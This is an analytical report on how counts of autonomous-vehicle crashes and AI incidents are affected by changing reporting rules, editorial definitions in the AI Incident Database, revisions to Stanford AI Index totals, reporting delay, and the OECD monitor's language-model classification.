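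Analysts can avoid the break by starting their series in June 2025. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between then and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The overall rate was 5.6 crashes per million miles, with 2.9 in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. Even under a constant reporting rule, Waymo's average could rise because it did more of its driving in Austin and less in Phoenix.

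### Applying the new rule to old reports

The new rule is mostly narrower than the old one, so analysts can apply at least part of it to older reports. For driver assistance, they can drop the older crashes in which a tow was the only serious outcome. They would also need to read some crash descriptions to check whether a vehicle struck the pedestrian or cyclist.

The $1,000 threshold is harder to apply to older crashes. Before June 2025 the cost of the damage had no effect on whether a crash counted, so companies had no reason to estimate it. Analysts could still calculate the lowest possible count under the new rule by removing every older crash in which another vehicle hit the automated one without a serious outcome, and the highest by keeping all of those crashes. They cannot adjust newer data to match the old rule, because companies no longer report the minor crashes it would have included.

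NHTSA publishes the two periods as separate files, divided by when companies submitted the information. A crash from May 2025 that a company first reported in July is in the newer file, so anyone comparing months should sort by crash date.

### Several reports for one crash

The order originally required carmakers and suppliers each to report a crash. The trade association Auto Innovators (2021) gave the example of a car with a camera, a radar and processors from three different suppliers. One crash could produce four reports, one from the carmaker and one from each supplier. The 2023 amendment made explicit that a company had to report a crash even if another company already had. Since June 2025, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information.

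Companies also file updated versions of their own reports. Keeping only the latest version of each report reduced Jang's 3,773 filings to 3,336. After removing crashes in car parks and those without confirmed use of the automated system, Jang had 3,031 reports of 2,668 separate crashes. About 12% of those reports repeated a crash already in the data. Many came from two pairs of companies: Cruise and its owner General Motors, and Waymo and the transport company Transdev. The share was presumably higher before June 2025, so the new rule would have lowered the number of reports even if every crash had still been counted.

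NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared identifier, and Jang found only five pairs of reports that NHTSA had missed. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the identifier may be missing or wrong if a company enters a vehicle's details incorrectly.

According to the same page, NHTSA used to sort crashes in its online charts by the technology that companies said a vehicle had, and now sorts them by the technology that was switched on before the crash. Companies had sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. NHTSA is working with them to correct this, so some crashes may move from one category to the other.

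### Crashes that manufacturers never hear about

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Robotaxi operators monitor their vehicles with cameras and other sensors, so they learn of most crashes quickly. Cars with driver assistance usually belong to private owners. Some of these cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, but the makers of others may not learn of a crash unless the owner complains or sues. Even then, the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on.

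Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. The first receives data from most of its cars and learns of 90, while the second relies on customers and learns of 15. The first appears six times as dangerous only because it captures a larger share of its crashes (c in the counting identity). If the second manufacturer starts selling cars that transmit data, its count will climb for years as they replace older models, even if it has no more crashes than before. NHTSA therefore cautions against treating the reports as representative of all crashes.

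### Matching crash definitions per mile

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires a common threshold, because robotaxi companies had to report crashes that caused only a scratch, while people often don't report minor crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, estimates that police never hear about half of all crashes involving human drivers and a third of those with injuries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026).

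*Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), compared crashes per mile for Waymo's driverless vehicles and for human drivers in the same areas and years. The data on human drivers' crashes came from state databases of police reports. For automated vehicles, the researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, read the company's description of each crash, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

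Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports that Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall. The main result rests on only about 60 Waymo crashes in just under 50 million miles of driving.

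The human and Waymo crash rates are not perfectly comparable. People sometimes fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report, which makes the human rate too low and understates Waymo's advantage. The comparison could also overstate that advantage. Jang reports that Teoh and colleagues judged about 22% of the crashes in their restricted sample to be reportable or possibly reportable, but that police were involved in 16% of the rest. If all of those police-involved crashes belonged in the count, it would rise by nearly 60%. Assuming the same proportions for Waymo, its rate would then be about half the human rate instead of a third, which would still be a large difference.

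The study's data end before the 2025 amendment, so the new threshold can't have affected its results. The same method should also work fairly well for later years, because most crashes serious enough to involve the police remain reportable. The descriptions may be a bigger problem, because the companies write them. Jang had a language model apply similar criteria to the files from both periods, and it found 230 clearly reportable crashes in 2021–2024 and 245 from January 2025 to August 2026. On the industry mileage estimated above, that would be a fall of 61% to 69% per mile. But among 512 crashes for which the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, the model classed 240 as not reportable, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police. If companies have started writing shorter descriptions, that explains some of the apparent improvement.

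IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for improvements to the federal monitoring system. Mileage figures from every company would help most, since researchers can calculate crash rates only for the few operators that publish their mileage.

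## The AI Incident Database: what its editors count as one incident

Most of the rules behind the AI Incident Database's count have no announced effective date. NHTSA announces one for each change to its crash-reporting rules, so analysts at least know where to look for a break in the data. The database's one-sentence definition of an incident has hardly changed since 2022, but its editors also follow detailed rules on causes, harm, near misses and campaigns, which they developed over years of deciding individual cases. Atherton and McGregor set these rules out most fully in Version 2 of the editors' guide, dated October 1, 2026. Nobody has published a measurement of how much any of them raises or lowers the count.

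### Three versions of the definition

The database opened in November 2020 under the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and its founders already hoped to measure trends. The launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, used policing as an example. Researchers could not easily show how the rate of AI incidents in policing was changing, and a search of the new database returned 14 incidents they could cite.

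| Year | Short definition of an incident |
|---|---|
| 2020 | An event that "caused or had the potential to cause physical, financial, or emotional harm", whether it affected people, animals or the environment |
| 2022 | "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated" |
| 2024 and 2026 | The 2022 wording, with "to people, property, or the environment" added after "event" |

The 2020 wording appears in Vice's *This Database Is Finally Holding AI Accountable*, along with the database's policy at the time of including doubtful incidents rather than rejecting them. The database's founder, Sean McGregor, used a stricter test in its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), that test required an AI system to have caused harm or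 "very nearly caused" it. The two tests differ greatly. A biased hiring algorithm has the potential to cause harm every day it runs, but it has very nearly caused harm only if someone came close to being harmed in a specific way.

The 2022 definition adopted the stricter idea and called it "near harm". It also introduced the word "alleged", so editors record what sources claim without having to establish that it is true. McGregor and colleagues explained in the blog post announcing the new definition that most decisions depended on whether somebody was alleging that an event met the criteria. The count can therefore rise because more people sue, complain or talk to journalists.

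*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the longer wording that the guide still uses. The added phrase probably excludes very little, because the guide's list of harms includes interference with civil liberties and damage to political institutions.

### Issues and variants

By late 2022 the editors had a queue of reports that seemed important but described no incident. At least nine were about facial recognition cameras that Israeli security forces had installed at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors were waiting for a known case in which the cameras had misidentified someone.

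They could instead have argued that the cameras violated Palestinians' privacy just by being there, which would have created an incident immediately. But the human guards might have imposed similar harms without the cameras, and an event that would have happened anyway does not count. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a separate category for such reports, the "issue", which is an alleged harm that has "yet to occur or be detected". Their blog post gave other examples, including research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software.

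Creating this category probably had little immediate effect on the number of incidents, since the reports came from a queue rather than the incident list. Its later effect is harder to judge, but editors who can file a borderline report elsewhere may be less inclined to stretch the definition of an incident to include it.

The same paper introduced "variants" to deal with repetition. If a checkpoint camera misidentifies hundreds of people, writing a full entry for each would overwhelm the editors. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system and causes as an incident already on file and results in similar harm. Under the proposed numbering scheme, a variant takes the original incident's number plus a suffix, so a count of incident numbers excludes variants. The editors expected to need variants because they had more than doubled the number of incidents on file during 2022 and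 thought generative AI would soon make the growth curve "vertical".

Version 2 of the guide slightly loosened the definition of a variant, from "the same" causes to "substantially similar" ones. That should produce more variants and fewer separate incidents. Editors may still open a new incident if treating the event as a variant would hide a distinct actor, place or institutional response.

Because a variant must involve the same system as the original incident, the database can count more incidents when less is known about them. Suppose two companies lose money to callers who have cloned an executive's voice. If investigators trace both calls to the same cloning product, the second fraud can be a variant of the first. If nobody identifies the product, the guide advises against calling the second fraud a variant, so the editors would probably create two incidents.

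### Which events qualify

Under Version 2, each submission must meet five criteria, which the guide clarifies with examples. Editors must be able to identify a specific event and an AI system. The system must have helped cause the event, someone or something must have suffered harm or near harm, and at least one source must support the essential facts.

| Event | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| A robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | Incident (near harm) |
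| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Not an incident |
| A bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who cloned a voice | Incident (near harm) |
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on | Issue or product error |
| An outage interrupts emergency care | Incident |
| An outage inconveniences thousands of users | Outside the database's scope |
| A lawyer files a brief containing citations that an AI invented | Incident |
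| The lawyer notices the false citations before filing | Issue or product error |
| A deepfake of an election candidate circulates and prompts an official complaint | Incident |
| Researchers make a deceptive image in a laboratory | Issue |

A harm passes the causal test if it probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. A fraud that relied on cloning the voice of the victim's daughter should pass, but one in which a chatbot only corrected the spelling in an email should fail, because the fraudster would probably have deceived the same victim anyway. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI, so the answer is always partly a guess. The guess matters more as AI becomes an everyday tool. If most fraudsters use a chatbot for something, a lenient editor could count a large share of ordinary fraud as AI incidents, while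 a strict one would count very little.

An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Suppose that a type of warehouse robot moves dangerously 100 times a year and workers stop it each time. All 100 events could qualify. If the manufacturer adds an automatic shut-off that stops 90 of these movements, only 10 still qualify, even though the robot starts to move dangerously as often as before. This way of counting is reasonable because the warehouse is safer, and it resembles the federal cyber rule after 2015.

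Attempted attacks on AI systems are harder to classify. Under the guide, editors should not treat every "blocked probe" as near harm, but they can accept an attempted exploit if a real target came close to harm and the attack failed because of outside intervention, a failed step or independent circumstances. Journalists rarely have enough technical detail to tell a failed step from a safeguard that worked, so two careful editors could easily disagree about the same attack.

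The editors count an invented legal citation as an incident if it entered a consequential legal process, such as a court case, even if the filing was later corrected. This rule is fairly easy to apply because courts keep dated records of what lawyers file, but it leaves out every false citation that a lawyer catches before filing. The count falls if lawyers start checking their drafts more carefully, and it rises if judges start checking filings more carefully, because more of the false citations then become public.

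A deepfake counts as an incident if someone uses or distributes it in the real world and this leads to harm or near harm. A scam can count from the time the scammer first sends the fake to a target, even if no money changes hands. Clearly labelled satire is usually outside the scope, and a political attack image doesn't count just because it is misleading. Editors also have to be satisfied that AI made the image or recording. According to the guide, a detection tool's output may not be enough to state this as a fact.

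Editors can depart from these default rules when applying them strictly would make an entry less accurate or less fair to the evidence. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor. It credits Atherton with contributing 902 new incidents, more than three times as many as the next two entries on the leaderboard combined. A small team probably applies the rules more consistently than a large one would, but one person's workload and judgement can then affect the count.

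### From reports to entries

Editors attach all reports of the same event to one entry. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the editors add the regulator's notice to the existing entry. The number of news stories about an event therefore shouldn't affect the incident count, as long as the editors recognise that the stories describe the same event.

The average entry now contains fewer reports than it used to. The database began with more than 1,000 reports of somewhat fewer than 100 incidents, or over ten reports each. At the end of 2022 it had more than 2,000 reports of slightly over 400 incidents, or about five each. By 2024, Paeth and colleagues were working with more than 3,000 reports of over 750 incidents, or about four each. Editors may have been dividing events more finely, admitting events that fewer newspapers covered, or spending less time adding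 reports to old entries, but these totals don't show which.

Paeth and colleagues describe several kinds of incident that have no natural unit. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use or when the harm ended, since some families lost custody of their children. The database has one entry for the scandal, but each family's case could reasonably be an incident. The database records car crashes both individually and in groups. Some crashes involving driver assistance have their own entries, while another entry covers a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

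Harm to society as a whole is harder still to divide into events. One entry records a finding that YouTube recommended election fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the election result. Paeth and colleagues said in 2024 that the database included such cases even when nobody could identify an individual victim. Under version 2, editors should file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular events. An editor applying this rule strictly might not admit the YouTube case as an incident today. If so, the rule became narrower between 2024 and 2026 while the short definition stayed the same.

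Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeated failures as an open problem for the whole field. They ask whether repeat occurrences should count as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people or deployments.

### One campaign with 40 targets

Version 2 says a coordinated campaign can be a single incident if the same people carried it out with the same tools and a common objective. It says separate incidents are usually preferable when sources independently document different victims, dates, countries or methods. A campaign can also have its own entry alongside an entry for one event within it.

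Suppose a group makes deepfake videos of 40 mayors in three countries, each appearing to recommend a fake investment, and posts them over two months. One video leads to a police investigation. Local newspapers cover 12 of the videos, including that one, in enough detail to establish when each appeared and who lost money.

| How the editors treat it | Entries |
|---|---|
| One operation with the same people, tool and aim | 1 |
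| The operation, plus the video that led to the police investigation | 2 |
| One entry for each country | 3 |
| One entry for each well-documented video | 12 |
| The operation, plus each well-documented video | 13 |
| The operation, plus all 40 videos, if reporters had documented every one | 41 |

An editor could justify any of these under the guide, although the last would be hard to defend because editors should not create entries just to have one for every post or target, and each smaller event must be useful to someone searching the database. If investigators identified the video tool, the editors could also make one video the main incident and treat the others as variants, which would again give one incident number.

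The choice has a large effect on the trend if such campaigns are common. Suppose the database records 300 other incidents a year and ten campaigns like this one. If the editors create one entry per campaign in the first year and 13 per campaign in the second, the total rises 39%, from 310 to 430, even though the number of campaigns, videos and victims hasn't changed.

The number of entries also depends on local journalism. In a country with many local newspapers, more of the 40 videos would have well-documented victims and could support separate entries. In the counting identity, better coverage usually raises the share of events captured, but here it also raises the number of entries that one campaign produces. Paeth and colleagues also note the opposite problem, in which journalists merge separate events into one story and leave out the details editors would need to separate them.

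This double counting is hard to remove because editors use the label "related incidents" both to link a campaign to an event within it and to link events that merely share a company or a lawsuit. A researcher would have to read the entries to find out which ones overlap.

The editors published the campaign rule in Version 2 on October 1, 2026, but they seem to have been following it before then. By 2024 the database contained entries for broad Russian disinformation campaigns and a separate one for a deepfake about Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. Atherton and McGregor describe Version 2 as incorporating established editorial practice, and its version history gives no date for Version 1.

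### Changes to old entries

Editors also revise entries long after creating them. Some revisions change the number of incidents in a year, while others affect only the counts for particular companies or systems.

| Change | Effect on yearly totals | Effect on counts by company or system |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an entry or reclassifying it as an issue | One fewer in that year | One fewer for each company and system named |
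| Merging two entries for the same event | One fewer | One fewer for those named in both |
| Moving an incident's date to another year | One fewer in one year, one more in another | Only the yearly breakdown changes |
| Merging two names for the same company | None | The surviving name's count usually rises |
| Adding a missing system tag | None | One more for that system |

Editors may have to remove an entry if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, for example because a supposed deepfake turns out to be genuine. Such corrections take time, so the most recent year probably contains more entries that editors will eventually remove. Reporting delay has the opposite effect, lowering that year's count because some incidents have not been added yet. Nobody has published figures that show which effect is larger.

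Re-dating has a more predictable direction. Under the guide, editors use the date of the harmful event or, for continuing harm, the date it began. If they can't establish that date, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then that of the first public report, and finally the publication date of their main source. These substitute dates normally come after the harm. Suppose a hiring system began rejecting qualified applicants in 2023, but the first available source is a lawsuit from 2025. The editors would date the incident to 2025 and move it to 2023 if they later learned from court documents when the rejections began. Such corrections will mostly move incidents from recent years to earlier ones, which makes growth look slower in later snapshots.

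Merging different spellings of a company's name doesn't change the yearly incident total, but it can change the company's count. If one spelling appears in 30 incidents, another appears in 12, and four incidents have both, the merged company has 38. A researcher who had followed only the first spelling would see a sudden 27% increase. Editors can't reverse a merge with the ordinary editing tools, though the old identifier redirects to the surviving one.

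System tags are a particular problem for anyone studying new technology. The guide asks editors to tag new incidents with both the specific product and a general class, such as "chatbots", when the evidence supports it. An editor who opens an old entry for another reason doesn't have to research its missing tags. Version 2 also expanded the vocabulary for AI agents and coding assistants. The number of incidents tagged "AI agent systems" could therefore rise partly because editors have only recently begun to use the label consistently.

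Counts by type of harm have a similar weakness. By 2024, researchers had applied the database's two main classification schemes to 214 and 188 of its more than 750 incidents, so each covered less than 30%. Sidhu and colleagues report that no scheme covered the whole database in 2026. A change in the share of incidents involving financial loss, for example, could simply reflect which incidents had been classified.

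### Limits on cleaning up the past

When editors carry out a broad clean-up of old entries, the guide requires them to follow a consistent rule and keep a record that would let someone recover the earlier data. These are good safeguards, and if the editors published the record, outsiders could measure the effect of a clean-up.

The guide's priorities for such projects are mostly fixing duplicate names, uninformative tags and weak dates. It includes no plan for checking whether older incidents still pass the causal test or the harm threshold. Incident 34, which Vice mentioned in its report on the launch, is about Amazon Alexa's tendency to respond to television commercials. An editor applying Version 2 might want evidence of a particular unwanted purchase before admitting it. Unless someone reopens such entries, the early years will keep some incidents that the current rules might exclude,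 which would make later growth look slower than under a single rule.

Atherton and McGregor warn that merging or renaming entities can change counts even when no new incident has occurred. They advise against using the counts to compare companies' safety without data on exposure, and they ask anyone doing a reproducible analysis to record the snapshot's date. The database offers snapshots for download, so a researcher could match two of them by incident number and find every entry that editors had removed or re-dated in between. Finding out why they made those changes would be harder, because editors' notes are brief and often optional.

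## The Stanford AI Index: different totals for the same years

People who claim that AI incidents are rising usually cite the Stanford AI Index, which publishes a new yearly total each spring. Over four editions, the Index has used two databases, and its figures imply two different totals for 2023. It also calculated its last two growth rates, 56.4% and 55%, in different ways. The first compares a new total with a revised one, and the second compares two totals as first published. Using either method for both years shows that growth slowed.

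| Edition | Database | Latest year covered | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AIAAIC Repository | 2021 | 260 | 26 times the 2012 total |
| 2024 | AI Incident Database | 2023 | 123 | +32.3% in a year |
| 2025 | AI Incident Database | 2024 | 233 | +56.4% in a year |
| 2026 | AI Incident Database | 2025 | 362 | "up from 233" (+55%) |

### A change of database

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository began in 2019 as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI, and it covers disputes as well as harm. *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023), a chapter of that year's Index, gives several examples. One is a project by Intel and a start-up to detect students' emotions over Zoom, which raised fears about privacy and discrimination. Another is criticism of the image generator Midjourney over copyright and artists' jobs. Neither involves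 a specific harmful event, so the editors of the AI Incident Database would probably file them as issues or leave them out. A third example, a deepfake of Ukraine's president telling the army to surrender, could count in both databases.

According to Stanford HAI, AIAAIC had 260 entries for 2021, while the AI Incident Database had fewer than 100. AIAAIC's wider scope presumably explains much of the gap, but its contributors may also have found more of the events that both databases would accept. Separating the two effects would require matching entries across the databases.

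Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, switched to the AI Incident Database for every year back to 2012, so the chart in that edition has no break from a change of source. But the chapter mentions AIAAIC only in a footnote and doesn't give both databases' totals for any year. A reader who took the latest figure from each edition would see an apparent fall of 53%, from 260 in 2021 to 123 in 2023.

The long-run multiples from the two databases look more alike. Ngo reported a 26-fold rise from 2012 to 2021, and Reuel reported growth of more than twentyfold from 2013 to 2023. This agreement is weak evidence because both multiples start from a tiny number. A 26-fold rise to 260 implies 10 AIAAIC entries for 2012, and finding 10 more cases from that year would cut the rise to 13-fold. Neither database existed in 2012 or 2013, so contributors had to find those early cases years later. Ngo and Reuel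 both warned that older incidents may be underreported.

Wording from the old source also stayed in use after the data changed. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts figures from the AI Incident Database, but its title and its two examples, one of which is the use of AI to monitor prisoners' calls in the United States, match the AIAAIC material in the 2023 Index. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) still has "controversies" in its title, although its description covers only cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm.

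### The total for 2023 grows by a fifth

The 2024 edition reported 123 incidents for 2023. A year later, Reuel (2025), in *Responsible AI*, reported 233 incidents for 2024 and called this a 56.4% increase. Dividing 233 by 1.564 gives 149, so the total for 2023 had grown by 26 incidents, or 21%, since the previous edition.

Reuel disclosed in a footnote that the database's totals change, including those for previous years. Stanford HAI repeated the warning in 2026, and Our World in Data passes it on. The footnote is accurate, and many people who publish such totals don't include one. However, it omits the size of the revisions and their direction, which in this case was upward.

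According to another footnote in the 2026 edition, the Index still relies on the AI Incident Database partly because of its "stable incident records". The individual records may be stable, but the yearly totals are less so. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) reported 265 incidents for 2024 at the start of July 2025, 14% more than the 233 published that spring. The 2026 edition still used 233 when it described the rise to 362 in 2025. Its chart gives a number only for 2025, so it has no revised figure for 2024.

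### Comparing totals of the same age

A year's total keeps growing after the year ends, as editors add incidents they had missed. Comparing the latest year's total with the previous year's updated total therefore makes the increase look too small, because the older total has had an extra year to grow. Comparing the totals first published for each year avoids most of this problem.

| Years compared | New total against revised total | Both totals as first published |
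|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | +32% (93 to 123) | |
| 2023 to 2024 | +56% (149 to 233) | +89% (123 to 233) |
| 2024 to 2025 | +37% (265 to 362) | +55% (233 to 362) |

The 93 for 2022 is calculated from the 32.3% increase reported in the 2024 edition. The Index never published a fresh total for 2022 because Ngo left that year out of the 2023 edition, citing the long time AIAAIC took to vet submissions. Waiting a year reduces the effect of reporting delay but makes the figures less timely.

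The annual growth rate fell between 2024 and 2025, from 89% to 55% on one measure and from 56% to 37% on the other. The headline rates of 56.4% and 55% make it look steady because the 2024 rate comes from the middle column and the 2025 rate from the right-hand column. Growth slowed only in percentage terms, since the first-published total rose by 110 incidents in 2024 and by 129 in 2025.

The 55% is the fairer figure for 2025, but its accuracy depends on whether the two snapshots were taken at the same time of year. If Stanford's researchers took the 2025 total a few weeks later in the year than the 2024 total, the editors had more time to add incidents, which can affect the growth rate. TechRound (2026) reported that the news site Cybernews had found 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database, 16 fewer than the Index reported. Using 346 would reduce the growth rate to 48%.

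The rise itself doesn't depend on the choice of snapshot. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that by October 2025, the incidents recorded for that year had passed the total for all of 2024. Reporting delay would have made this increase look smaller, because the 2025 records covered only ten months and were still incomplete, while editors had been adding to the full 2024 records for most of a year.

### Late entries

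The editors' lists show how many incidents they add after the Index goes to print. In August 2026, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 incidents added to the database between May and July. The first 122 have the following dates.

| Year of the event | Incidents among the first 122 |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 72 |
| 2025 | 37 |
| 2024 | 4 |
| 2023 | 3 |
| 2020–2022 | 3 |
| No date given | 3 |

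One of the 2023 incidents is a stroke that a patient allegedly suffered that May because of an AI-enabled navigation system used in sinus surgery. The incident was added to the database three years later.

The 37 incidents from 2025 would raise that year's total from 362 to 399, unless editors removed or re-dated others. A second comparison, using each year's total as of the following July, shows a rise of 51%, from 265 for 2024 to about 399 for 2025. The real rise may be somewhat larger, because the 399 leaves out any incidents the editors added between Stanford's count and the start of May. The estimate of roughly 50% growth therefore still holds after a few more months of late entries.

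Some incidents are added late because a lawsuit or news story takes time to appear, and others because an editor goes looking for them. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local press. At least six of the 37 incidents from 2025 are from Kosovo. Similar searches of news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and elsewhere in south-eastern Europe had taken place in the previous three months (AI Incident Database, 2026). These searches make the record more complete, but they also raise the count for 2025 by an amount that depends on which searches an editor ran in the spring of 2026. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

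The pace of editing also varies. Atherton (2026), in an earlier *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 108 new entries for November 2025 to January 2026. Editors added 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that. A chart of entries by date added would show a 36% jump in the last period, even though 50 of the first 122 entries added in that period were from earlier years or had no date.

### Late entry or a new rule?

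The total for 2023 could have risen from 123 to 149 in several ways. The editors might have added 26 late entries and changed nothing else, or added 40 and removed or re-dated 14. Some of the additions might also be events they would have rejected in early 2024. The public totals give only the net change, so readers can't tell how much came from late entry and how much from redefinition.

Late entry probably explains most of the difference between the totals. Three months of ordinary additions can raise a recent year's total by 10%, as the mid-2026 batch shows, and the short definition of an incident barely changed between the two editions. The editors' more detailed rules are harder to exclude as a cause, because most of them have no announced start date.

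The two causes also overlap. Editors judge a late entry by the rules they follow when they add it, so a 2023 event added in 2026 has to meet the 2026 standard. Two of the late Kosovo entries cover AI-generated airport videos of diaspora voters, one set supporting the politician Albin Kurti and the other opposing him. Another editor, or the same editor in another year, might have treated them as one episode of election manipulation. Each year's total therefore mixes incidents admitted under older and newer rules, even if nobody recodes old records.

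A researcher could separate the causes by matching downloads from early 2024 and early 2025, reading the 2023 incidents that appear only in the later one, and judging whether they would have qualified under the early 2024 rules. The net change is only 26 incidents, so this might take a few days.

### Surfshark's quiet autumn

Delays in reporting can also make harm seem to fall. Surfshark, which sells online privacy software, downloaded the database on January 16, 2024. Its *2023 was a record year for AI incidents* (2024) lists 54 incidents for the first quarter of 2023, 33 for the second, 14 for the third and 22 for the fourth. The company inferred from the low numbers late in the year that businesses seemed to be starting to prevent such incidents.

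Surfshark gives the year's total as 121, but the quarterly figures add up to 123, which matches the 2024 Index. That difference also explains why the growth rates differ, since the increase from 93 incidents in 2022 is 30% with a total of 121 and 32.3% with a total of 123.

Delay in adding incidents probably explains some of the decline, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Surfshark took its data just 16 days after the fourth quarter ended, when editors had already had more than nine months to find incidents from the first. By the 2025 edition of the Index, the total for 2023 had grown by 26. Even if all 26 incidents belonged to the second half of the year, that half would have 62 incidents to the first half's 87. Only substantial removals or re-dating of first-half incidents could close the remaining gap. Delay also fits poorly with the order of the last two quarters, because it should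 have reduced the fourth quarter's count more than the third's.

Prevention is still a weak explanation. The count for the first quarter of 2023 may have been unusually high because journalists were writing about ChatGPT, which had come out at the end of November 2022, and OpenAI was involved in more than 25% of the 2023 incidents. Later data also count against a lasting improvement, since the first-published total for 2024 averages 58 incidents a quarter, more than in the busiest quarter of 2023. Companies might have made their systems safer while use grew even faster, but an incident count can't show that without data on how much the systems were used.

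Surfshark had made a better forecast from data it collected seven months earlier, in June 2023. Surfshark (2023) noted that the first five months of 2023 had more than half as many incidents as all of 2022, and expected the growth to continue.

### Correcting for reporting delay

Epidemiologists and insurers often face the same problem, because some cases and claims reach them months late. They arrange their counts in a table with one row for each year of events and one column for each snapshot date. The published figures for the AI Incident Database fill in part of such a table.

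| Year of the event | June 2023 | 2024 Index | 2025 Index | July 2025 | 2026 Index | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 93 | | | | |
| 2023 | | 123 | 149 | under 163 | | |
| 2024 | | | 233 | 265 | | |
| 2025 | | | | 163 (half a year) | 362 | about 399 |

The "under 163" figure follows from The National's remark that 2025 was already the second-highest year, with 163 incidents recorded for its first half. The 399 figure is the estimate from Atherton's list.

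Reading along a row shows how one year's total grows. The first-published totals of 123, 233 and 362 lie on a diagonal, and comparing them means comparing years at about the same age. The rows also give a way to estimate how far a new total still has to grow:

expected later total = new total × (older year's later total ÷ older year's first total)

For 2023, the ratio is 149 ÷ 123, or 1.21. Multiplying the first totals for 2024 and 2025 by this ratio predicts that they will rise to about 282 and 439 incidents after another year. The 2024 count had reached 265 by July 2025, which is consistent with that prediction. The growth rate between the two predictions is still 55%, because both years are multiplied by the same ratio. The correction changes the growth rate when only one year's total has had time to grow. Comparing the first total for 2025, 362, with the predicted 282 for 2024 would give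 a rise of only 28%.

The same method works for quarters. Suppose, as an invented example, that past snapshots showed that editors had typically added half of a quarter's incidents 16 days after it ended, and 90% after nine months. Surfshark's count would rise from 22 to 44 for the fourth quarter and from 54 to 60 for the first. The fall between them would shrink from 59% to 27%. Anyone with a series of old downloads could calculate the real shares.

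The correction assumes that delays stay the same from year to year, and a single ratio from 2023 is weak evidence that they do. Delays can change when editors search old newspapers or when the editing team grows or shrinks. The ratio also includes the effects of removals and rule changes, so it predicts what the database will contain without showing why.

A fuller table could at least help readers notice that the rule had changed. Late entries mostly affect recent years, and fewer arrive as a year gets older. If editors recoded the whole database under a wider definition, the totals in every row would rise in the same column, including those for years that had long been stable. A sudden increase in the total for 2016 would be a good reason to ask the editors what they had done, although a search through old news archives could produce the same pattern.

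The "Reporting Lag" chart on the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page measures the time from an incident to the first published report about it. The correction requires the time from the incident to its entry in the database, which also includes the time editors took to find the report. Much of the delay for the Kosovo videos seems to have come after publication, since local journalists had already covered them.

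## The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor: old records reclassified by language models

The Stanford AI Index also charts a much larger series from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find incidents in news reports. In November 2024 the OECD replaced the original software with language models and began using them to reclassify older records too. By early 2026 it seems to have removed or merged about 5,000 entries, equal to two fifths of the earlier total. The effect on any particular month is not public, so it is hard to tell how much the change altered the trend.

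### From news stories to entries

The monitor gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same incident or development into an "event". According to the OECD's methodology, the monitor takes only events tagged with an AI concept, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". There are about 1,000 of these a day.

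A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, first reads a summary of each event and discards events that seem to involve neither harm nor a risk of it. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each news article from its text, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event that GPT-4o first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled as hazards.

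The last step is meant to prevent duplicates. The software converts the event's summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten existing entries with the most similar numbers. It then uses another model, o3-mini, to assess whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, the event gets its own entry.

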